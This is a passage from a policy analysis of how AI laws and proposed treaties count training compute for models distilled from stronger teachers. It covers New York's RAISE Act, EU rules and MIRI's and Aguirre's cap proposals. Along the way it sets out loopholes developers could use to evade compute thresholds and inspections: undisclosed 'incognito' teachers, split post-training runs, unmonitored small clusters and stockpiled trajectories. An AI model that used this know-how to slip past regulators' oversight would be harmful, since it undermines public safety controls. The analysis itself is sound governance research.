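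The clause also covered only one generation of distilled models. The teacher had to have passed 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, so a model distilled from a distilled model did not qualify. The teacher did not have to be on the market, however. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher, which a company trains above a threshold, never releases, and uses only to produce a student below the threshold. The New York definition covered that student, but the state could apply it only if it found out about the teacher.

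### What the $5 million covered

The Act defined compute cost as what the compute for "the final training run" would cost at average US cloud prices when training began. If a student has its own base model, it's unclear whether the final run includes pre-training. The invented 30-billion-parameter student shows the difference this makes, assuming it trains on Nvidia H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour.

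| What counts as the final run | FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the trajectories | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 250 | $500 | $750 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 million | $3.8 million | $5.6 million |

If pre-training counts, whether the student's cost reaches the $5 million floor depends on chip rental prices that month. If only fine-tuning counts, its developer would have to train it on about 20 trillion tokens of teacher output, 10,000 times as many as it used, to reach the floor. A developer that starts from a free base model, as DeepSeek and Ai2 did, has an even stronger argument that it paid only for the fine-tuning. If that argument holds, the clause would not have covered their students, even with a frontier model as the teacher.

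Including pre-training is more natural when the teacher supplies probabilities throughout, as in Apple's experiments, because the whole run is then distillation. Under either reading, the cost excludes failed experiments and generating synthetic data. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI point out that the final run is only the last step in developing a model and that the full cost is much higher.

The floor was added late. The New York State Senate's original bill of March 2025 had the distillation clause but no minimum cost. A commenter on the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the bill imagined a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialised models, where an intern then spent a couple of hundred dollars distilling a very large open model. The commenter thought the floor kept the fund out of the law. The example is slightly off, since only money spent on frontier models counted toward the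 $100 million that made a company a "large developer", but a floor does exclude the intern's model.

### Who had duties

The Act placed duties only on large developers, defined as those that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent a total of more than $100 million on compute to train such models. A company that only distilled models, at $6 million each, would have passed that threshold with its seventeenth.

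The clause therefore applied mainly to companies that had already trained a frontier model from scratch and were making smaller versions of it. Before deploying such a student, the company had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, record its tests and put safeguards in place. It could not deploy the student if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

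Mowshowitz asked OpenAI's o3-pro how many distilled models would pass $5 million. It estimated that probably none did in June 2025, except possibly Anthropic's Claude Haiku, and that about six companies besides the frontier developers would be making such models by 2029. These are a language model's guesses, but they fit the arithmetic.

The Act also addressed distillation through duties on the teacher model's developer. The developer's safety protocol had to describe tests of whether the model could be "used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. It would be hard to assess that risk without considering who might train on the model's outputs.

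### The rewrite of 2026

The rewrite was a chapter amendment, a separate bill with the changes a governor requests in return for signing the original. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Hochul reportedly threatened either to replace the bill's entire text with California's AI safety law or to veto the bill. City & State New York (2025) reported that she opened negotiations with a proposal nearly identical to that law, SB 53, which California had softened at the urging of AI developers.

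The amending bill, S8828, from the New York State Senate (2026), repeals the whole 2025 article, including this clause, and replaces it with one that does not mention distillation. The new article also omits the test of whether a model could help create another frontier model.

The clause may have been in force for about a week. Hochul signed the 2025 text on 19 December and the amendment on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 2025 text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March, eight days before she signed the amendment.

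None of the published reasons for the rewrite concerns distillation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the original put "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Global Relay (2025) reported that she also wanted "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". A definition based on "similar" capabilities was certainly unspecific, but the clause more likely disappeared because the negotiators worked from California's text, which never had one. Lawyers who summarised the amended law paid little attention to the clause's removal. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists three changes, to the definition of a large developer, the penalties and the starting date, and omits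 the removal of the distillation clause.

In October 2025, Gluck wrote in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the clause extended New York's coverage to smaller models derived from large ones. The January 2026 edition calls the scope of the two laws identical, apart from New York's exemption for universities and its limit to models developed, deployed or operated in the state. Both laws now define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count covers the original training run and, in New York's wording, "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

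Like the EU's rule on inherited weights, this provision counts a model's own later training but not the training of another model whose text it learned from. The invented student counts as 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirty-seventh of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. A large company could therefore distil its flagship into a small model and release it without the transparency report required for the flagship, as long as the small model's own training stays below the threshold.

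Regulators could restore only part of the clause. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements, and might use this power to ask frontier developers which models theirs were distilled from. Using it on a distilled model that the law doesn't define as a frontier model would be much harder. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them.

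### Whether to count the teacher

Most rules count only the compute used to train the student, leaving out the compute used to train its teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small text-processing model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier would count the teacher's training because they want to leave developers few ways to shrink a reported total without making the model less capable, and distillation is an obvious way to do that. They exempt free, openly available resources, which are often hard to trace, so the total can depend heavily on where the base model and teacher came from. If the invented student's developer pre-trained it and paid for a closed teacher, the student counts as 2.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer downloaded both the base model and the teacher, only the generated trajectories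 and the fine-tuning count, about 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The second total is 46,000 times smaller, even though the two students could have identical parameters.

The Frontier Model Forum, the association of large AI companies, counts much less compute. Its guidance on measuring training compute treats a system as one model only if it was trained end to end, at least partly. Two models trained separately and then joined count together if the developer trains the combination further, but a chat model and a separate safety filter do not. The guidance doesn't mention distillation, but a teacher and a student usually have separate training runs, so a plain reading excludes the teacher's compute. The guidance also excludes discarded versions of a model, because information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model". That reason applies less clearly to a teacher, since the student trains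 directly on what the teacher wrote.

The guidance also accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. The developer of the hypothetical student model could therefore leave out the compute used to generate trajectories, even if the Forum's method included it.

Casper and colleagues observe that the Frontier Model Forum's guidance, the only openly available guidance they knew of, represents industry interests. It is also hard to reconcile with the Forum's own 2026 warning about unauthorised distillation, because a distiller's compute total would not reflect the model it copied.

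### Four rules applied to one student

The hypothetical student's teacher was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $280 million at $2 per chip-hour. The table applies four rules to the student. The third adds a fraction of the teacher's compute equal to the fraction of the student's training tokens that came from the teacher. The teacher supplied 2 billion of about 15 trillion tokens, or 0.013%, so this rule adds 2.7 × 10²² FLOP.

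| Rule | Student's total (FLOP) | Systemic-risk duties above 10²⁵ (EU) | Frontier-model duties above 10²⁶ (New York) | Allowed under a 10²⁵ cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher compute | 2.70 × 10²⁴ | No | No | Yes |
| All teacher compute | 2.03 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share by tokens | 2.73 × 10²⁴ | No | No | Yes |
| Inherited status, $5 million floor | 2.70 × 10²⁴ | Only if similar to its teacher and above the floor | Same conditions | Not if it meets those conditions |

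Neither the EU nor New York currently counts a teacher's training compute, so these versions of the laws are hypothetical. In New York, any frontier developer must publish a transparency report that includes the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its assessments under that framework, send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use, and file a disclosure statement.

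Full attribution would require a second change to New York's law. The Act defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. The student's developer used only 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it could argue that it had no duties even if its model counted as a frontier model.

Sharing by tokens doesn't track how much the student gains from the teacher. A small set of trajectories can change what an agent can do, as it did for SERA's students, yet the rule adds almost no compute for it. If the teacher supplied probabilities for all 15 trillion tokens of pre-training, the rule would add the full 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By Apple's scaling law, that kind of distillation was worth about as much as doubling the student's own compute.

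Inherited status doesn't require this arithmetic, because it depends only on whether the teacher was above the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos's stricter version has no cost floor or capability condition, so duties would apply to the hypothetical student whatever it cost. Their other proposal makes the threshold ten times lower for distilled models. The student would be covered under the EU's lowered threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, but not under the United States' lowered threshold of 10²⁵.

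### Objections to attribution

Full attribution counts a teacher's training compute again for every student. This would be a serious mistake in a national compute budget, because the total would include operations that nobody performed. A threshold avoids the problem because it applies to each student separately, and a thousand students of the same teacher may all have learned from the same 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The practical difficulty is the number of reports. Under the Forum's guidance, a developer that makes many variants of one foundation model reports only the best of them in each six-month period. A regulator could reduce the number of reports by extending this approach to one developer's students of one teacher.

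A student model's developer often doesn't know how much compute was used to train the teacher. This is a strong objection to any rule that depends on the exact amount, but a weaker one to inherited status, which depends only on whether the teacher was above the threshold. From 2027, New York's transparency reports should make this public for most teachers, because developers must publish one for each new frontier model they deploy in the state. A regulator could treat every model with such a report as an above-threshold teacher. This approach would miss teachers whose identity is hidden and foreign models that are never deployed in New York.

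AI-written text on the web is harder to handle because the 2025 definition did not require intent. Pre-training on web pages is arguably a supervised technique, and if some of the pages contain a frontier model's answers, the developer has used that model's output. Only the conditions on size and capability would have kept the clause from applying to a large part of the industry. A better definition would cover only outputs that a developer requested from the teacher or obtained from someone who did. Public datasets would then need their own rule, or they would leave the same gap as the EU's exemption.

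Opponents of the New York bill focused on small companies. Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called it "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". Mowshowitz replied that none of the 9,000 would have to do anything, and given the $100 million condition he was very probably right. But distillation concerns regulators because it is cheap, and a minimum cost exempts the cheapest cases. A minimum high enough to exempt small teams also exempts their most capable student models. A team of six built Orca, one of the distilled models that Pistillo and Villalobos discuss. The invented student's developer could spend $500 on fine-tuning and gain whatever skill the trajectories can transfer.

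The opposite error is to burden a weak student because its teacher was strong. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, gained almost nothing on terminal tasks from GPT-5.6 Sol's runs. If GPT-5.6 Sol is above the threshold, full attribution and Pistillo and Villalobos's stricter rule would both treat the result as a frontier model. The New York clause would not, as long as "similar" is given some real meaning. Its best feature was that it tied the student's status to what the student could do, although its drafters didn't specify how to determine that.

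### Testing the student

A regulator could ignore the question of teachers and test what each model can do. Epoch AI suggests combining compute with benchmarks and expert testing, or regulating applications and whole organisations instead of models. The Forum would also prefer thresholds based on capability once the methods are mature. California came close to such a definition in a May 2024 draft of SB 1047, a bill the governor later vetoed. The draft covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Unlike the EU's standard for designation, this standard would not have risen with the frontier, because the draft fixed the year.

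Testing every model would be wasteful, so a teacher's status could still help decide which ones to test. A law could require tests of any model whose developer deliberately trained it on a frontier model's outputs, however little the training cost, and impose further duties only if the student did well. For the invented student, 500 agentic tasks with ten attempts each and 20,000 tokens per attempt would take 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even at a tenth of the efficiency assumed for training, that is less than $100 of chip time. Writing good tasks costs far more, but a regulator could pay for them once and keep them secret.

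Such tests would still miss some capable models. SERA lost much of its skill when the surrounding software changed, so a model can fail a test and succeed with different software. A later developer can also fine-tune a released student for a few hundred dollars, making the original result out of date. A developer who denies using a teacher model would escape the tests unless the regulator could test models on suspicion.

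These faults are tolerable for duties such as reporting and risk assessment, because a regulator can test again and add duties later. They are less tolerable for a cap, which is meant to prevent certain models from existing, because a student can't be tested until it has been trained.

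## Proposals for a worldwide cap and the teachers that would remain

Two proposals from 2025 would impose a worldwide ban on training above a set amount of compute. Their limits differ by a factor of a thousand. The proposal with the lower limit has no rule on distillation, while the other counts all of a teacher's training compute toward its student's total. Under both, existing models could still be used as teachers for new ones.

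### Two caps a thousandfold apart

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty against building AI that is substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose inspectors would monitor every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) calls this the most restrictive compute proposal in the literature.

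In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre also wants to prevent superintelligence. He proposes a much higher cap and relies on liability law and licensing to control the models below it.

| | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Training ban above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Reporting above | 10²² FLOP, with inspectors' approval | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Later training of a finished model | At most 10²³ FLOP | Added to the original model's total |
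| Running a model | Allowed on monitored chips | At most 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
| Distillation | Not mentioned | The teacher's training counts |
| Synthetic data | No rule | The compute used to prepare the data counts |
| Existing models | May stay in use | No exemption if above the cap |

The MIRI draft treats any training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, which it limits to 10²³ FLOP. The article bans any post-training run above this limit, but in the commentary the thresholds cover the total operations used to train an AI. If inspectors followed the article literally, a developer could exceed the limit in total by carrying out several runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP on the same model.

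Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. A teacher's parameters stay fixed while it generates trajectories, so on a plain reading neither the generation compute nor the teacher's training compute counts toward the student's compute. The draft's definition of methods used to create frontier models includes "data generation", but no article limits data generation. The draft bans research into methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for capable general-purpose AI, or that are designed to evade the thresholds. This might cover new distillation methods, but developers already know the existing ones.

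Above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to disclose all its training data and use only techniques on an approved list, so the coalition could refuse a run that relied on a stronger teacher. Below 10²² FLOP, a developer would need no permission, and most of the fine-tuning described so far used less than that. SERA used less than 10²¹ FLOP, and DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student used about 2.5 × 10²¹. With 10²² FLOP, a developer could train a model of that size on 52 billion tokens, at least 65 times as many as SERA used. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster their proposal would leave unmonitored, could do this in 7.3 days.

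The limit on post-training would have hindered R1 itself more, because its post-training took up to about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The draft therefore restricts making a new reasoning model far more than copying one.

Aguirre's accounting is much broader. He counts every computation that could have changed a model's output, including those used to produce its training data and to train any models that wrote those data. The hypothetical 30-billion-parameter student would count as 2.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of his cap. He counts each computation only once, so the total doesn't double with every generation when models train on the output of all their predecessors. Any student of a teacher above the cap would also exceed the cap and be illegal, however little it had learned.

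Aguirre would stop tracing computation "where a human has provided a significant change to the input", but doesn't define "significant". If rewriting a reasoning trace for readability counts as significant, a developer could hire editors and leave the teacher's compute out of the count. If posting a model's answer on a website doesn't count, a single above-cap model whose text reached the web could put every later model trained on web pages over the cap. The second outcome is more likely because Aguirre would count a computation unless there is a clear reason to think it made no difference.

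### Open-weight models against the two caps

Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP in training by mid-2025, many of them with open weights. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using these models. The table gives their rounded estimates for R1 and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The other figures come from the usual formula and developers' reported token counts.

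| Open-weight model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above MIRI's 10²⁴ | Above Aguirre's 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 7.6 × 10²³ | No | No |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| GLM-4.5 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

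The last of these, from Meta, is the largest published open model by training compute, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. It is unlikely to be the best teacher, because it dates from 2024, before open models were trained to reason at length. Kimi K3 is much more capable. Assuming it has 50 billion active parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, its pre-training took about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

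None of these models comes near 10²⁷ FLOP, even with their teachers' compute added. Aguirre set his cap above every model that existed in March 2025, so at first it would not have required withdrawing any of them. Developers of the leading closed models haven't published their training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether any model has passed 10²⁷ FLOP since.

Some of the models above MIRI's cap would fit on hardware that the draft leaves unmonitored, such as a cluster of sixteen H100s, which has 1,280 gigabytes of memory. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. If the chips ran at a tenth of the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for training, R1 could write 2 billion tokens in a little over a day, and the same cluster could then train a student on those tokens. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need 1,400 gigabytes even at half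 a byte per parameter, slightly more than the cluster has.

### Seven places to find a teacher

Once large training runs stop, a developer below the cap could look for an above-cap teacher in several places. Some teachers could still respond to a student model's own attempts, while others would exist only as saved outputs.

| Source | What it supplies | Can anyone withdraw it? | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
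| Published weights | Live feedback, including token probabilities | No, though inspectors can control large clusters that run them | Knowledge stops at the training date, but the model can read new documents |
| Closed models kept in service | Live answers, usually without probabilities or full reasoning | Yes, by the company or its government | As above, unless the company updates the model within the limits |
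| Saved trajectories | Fixed data | Only while private, and nobody can prove that all copies are gone | Tools and formats change |
| AI text on the web | Fixed data, mostly answers without the actions behind them | No | Later text dilutes it, and its origin becomes harder to trace |
| Stolen weights | Live feedback, including probabilities | Only if someone finds the copies or the chips running them | As for published weights |
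| Exempt government projects | Live feedback within the project | Yes, by that government | May improve |
| States outside the agreement | Live feedback, or fixed data if they publish it | Not by the members, except through pressure or force | May improve |

Distillation adds less danger when the teacher's weights are published than when the teacher is closed, because anyone who can train a student on an open model can also use that model directly. The student is still cheaper to run and easier to hide. A company that switches off its closed model can't switch off the students that other developers have already trained on its answers. Aguirre expects even closed models to spread unless their developers can give very high assurance of security, and he would not exempt open models from safety rules.

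The table's last two rows are the only sources of new, stronger teachers. The MIRI draft has no specific exemption for government projects, but its technical body may authorise training above the cap for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and safety evaluations. The United States and China could each veto such training. Military and intelligence facilities might also get more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors, a concession Scher and colleagues make so that the treaty is acceptable.

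Under the proposed agreement, member countries would deny AI chips to states that don't join. Those states could still rent monitored chips and query models in member countries, although the commentary suggests banning both if necessary. If a state outside the agreement trained a stronger model and published its weights, every developer below the cap could use it as a new teacher.

### The ceiling set by old teachers

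The argument that a cap would still work despite these teachers is that they would stop improving. Distillation can spread the skill of existing models to more developers, but if nobody trains a larger model, there is no better one to copy. SERA's results for coding agents offer some support, since its students scored below their teachers on the full benchmark. Old teachers also lack information about software released after their training, and the students' limited size prevents them from learning everything their teachers can do.

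A ceiling of this kind can be higher than any one teacher's score. If three teachers each solve half of a set of tasks, and their successes are independent, then between them they solve 87.5% of the tasks, and a student could train on all the successful runs. Real teachers fail on many of the same tasks, so the gain would be smaller, but Nvidia did use more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. A student can also surpass its teacher by practising, as one narrowly did in experiments by Lyu and colleagues.

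Better algorithms would also increase the capability that models can reach under the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match today's runs of 3 × 10²⁴ after one year and the invented teacher's 2 × 10²⁶ in less than five. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research into more efficient training. Without that ban, models trained below the cap would catch up with the old teachers even if no one distilled those teachers.

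A ceiling also helps only if it is below the level at which models become dangerous. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models that existed in August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence substantially through inference alone. That judgment is out of date for the teachers now available. K3, which anyone can download, came out almost a year later and close to the frontier, so it is probably ahead of every model that existed when they wrote. Aguirre concedes that unless a compute limit is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent AGI (general-purpose AI at or above human level) powerful enough to cause acute harm.

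There is less evidence of dangerous skills in students trained below the cap than in their existing teachers. The published experiments tested software repair, search and mathematics, and none used runs from a current frontier model on a large scale. If a published model is already dangerous, a cap on training comes too late to prevent it, and Scher and colleagues say that governments would then have to control inference as well.

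A developer without any above-cap teacher could try to make up for it with inference. By Ord's rule of thumb for converting inference into pre-training, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 2,000 times the usual inference to perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶. For a model with 10 billion parameters, 100,000 such amplified runs of 20,000 tokens would take

2 × 10¹⁰ × 20,000 × 2,000 × 100,000 = 8 × 10²² FLOP

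This is less than a tenth of the compute used to train the model, but a cluster of 16 H100s would still need about two months, even at training speed. The plan depends on the rule of thumb holding over a very large range, and on self-training working much better than it has in loops such as R-Zero. Existing teachers are a far more reliable source of training data, so for now inference is a weak substitute for them.

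These arguments suggest that a ban's date matters at least as much as its FLOP limit. Every model released before the ban raises the level of the teachers available to student models, and the ban can't undo that.

### Lowering the cap over time

Both proposals allow for a lower cap. In Aguirre's plan, an international agency could reduce it to compensate for better algorithms. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends adjusting the threshold based on tests of models' capabilities. The MIRI draft provides for such tests, but only on models from declared training runs, so most fine-tuned students would not be tested.

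A lower cap would reduce what a new model can learn in pre-training. It would limit a student built on an existing base model much less, because that pre-training has already happened. It would also turn more existing models into above-cap teachers. Qwen2.5's 7-billion-parameter model is under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP but would be over a cap of 10²³. Under Aguirre's rule, a reclassified model's future students would be illegal, and the ban on deploying above-cap models would presumably apply to the model itself. He doesn't say what should happen to students that developers had already trained.

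Enforcement limits how far the cap can fall. Sixteen H100s could reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so a lower cap would require inspectors to monitor smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues say it may become quite difficult to find clusters of fewer than 100 chips, and they already expect clusters of 16 to be challenging to find.

### Limiting later training

A limit on post-training targets distillation more directly, but it would have to be below 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of the limit in the MIRI draft, to catch fine-tuning on the scale of SERA. A single H100 reaches 10²¹ FLOP in about 12 days, and the draft never requires the owner of a single chip to register it. LIMO's training would take at most half a day on one chip.

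Such a limit could still stop a developer from turning an old base model into something much stronger through large-scale reinforcement learning. But a developer can replace much of that reinforcement learning with a teacher's solutions. Aguirre's alternative of counting the teacher's training avoids this problem in principle, but a regulator would have to find out which model was the teacher, and someone who fine-tunes a model on a few chips is unlikely to disclose it.

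### Controlling inference

Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second is meant to stop an AI system from thinking too fast, but it would hardly slow the production of training data. At the limit, very roughly equivalent to 100,000 H100s, the hypothetical teacher could generate its million trajectories in 40 seconds. A limit on the total number of tokens each customer receives would be more effective.

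The MIRI draft relies on distinguishing training from inference. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables can prevent training while still allowing inference. But a teacher model is doing ordinary inference when it writes trajectories or scores a student's attempts. An inspector who verified that a data center did no training would have no reason to object to either.

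Inspectors would instead have to examine what the model was being used for. Scher and colleagues say this is much harder than detecting the creation of a new model, and that it is unclear how reliable such monitoring would be. A million coding runs collected for distillation may look the same as a million runs by customers repairing software. The students are also harder to monitor than a teacher in a data center. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that distilled models increasingly run on local or privately controlled hardware.

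### Restricting the old models

The most direct remedy is to restrict the teachers. Governments could order companies to withdraw their most capable closed models, or to offer them only to customers whose identity and use they have checked. Either restriction would take away some of the benefits of existing AI, which Scher and colleagues want people to keep. They also count on continued access to monitored chips as a reason for states to join, and the restrictions could weaken that reason.

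Published weights can't be recalled, but the largest models need a lot of memory to run. In a later paper, Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters to defend against training spread over many small sites. The same limit would make old teachers harder to run. If the coalition lowered the monitoring threshold to 8 H100s, which Scher and colleagues consider possible, an unmonitored cluster would have 640 gigabytes of memory. R1 would no longer fit at one byte per parameter, but it would still fit if compressed to half a byte per parameter.

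Chips could also enforce restrictions. Aguirre describes hardware that performs only a set amount of computation before it needs new permission, so a regulator can turn a model off by withholding permission. He says the relevant chips already have the features for a first version. But Scher and colleagues expect mechanisms that could withstand a competent state to take two to five years to develop, and they would keep inspectors on site until then.

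Restrictions on closed models would achieve most if they came before the ban on training. MIRI's draft would probably take effect in stages, beginning with transparency measures, and developers who saw a ban coming would have a strong incentive to record as many trajectories as they could. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba took only about six weeks. If a treaty took a year to negotiate and the best closed models remained available to all customers in the meantime, developers would have a large supply of saved trajectories that no later rule could remove.
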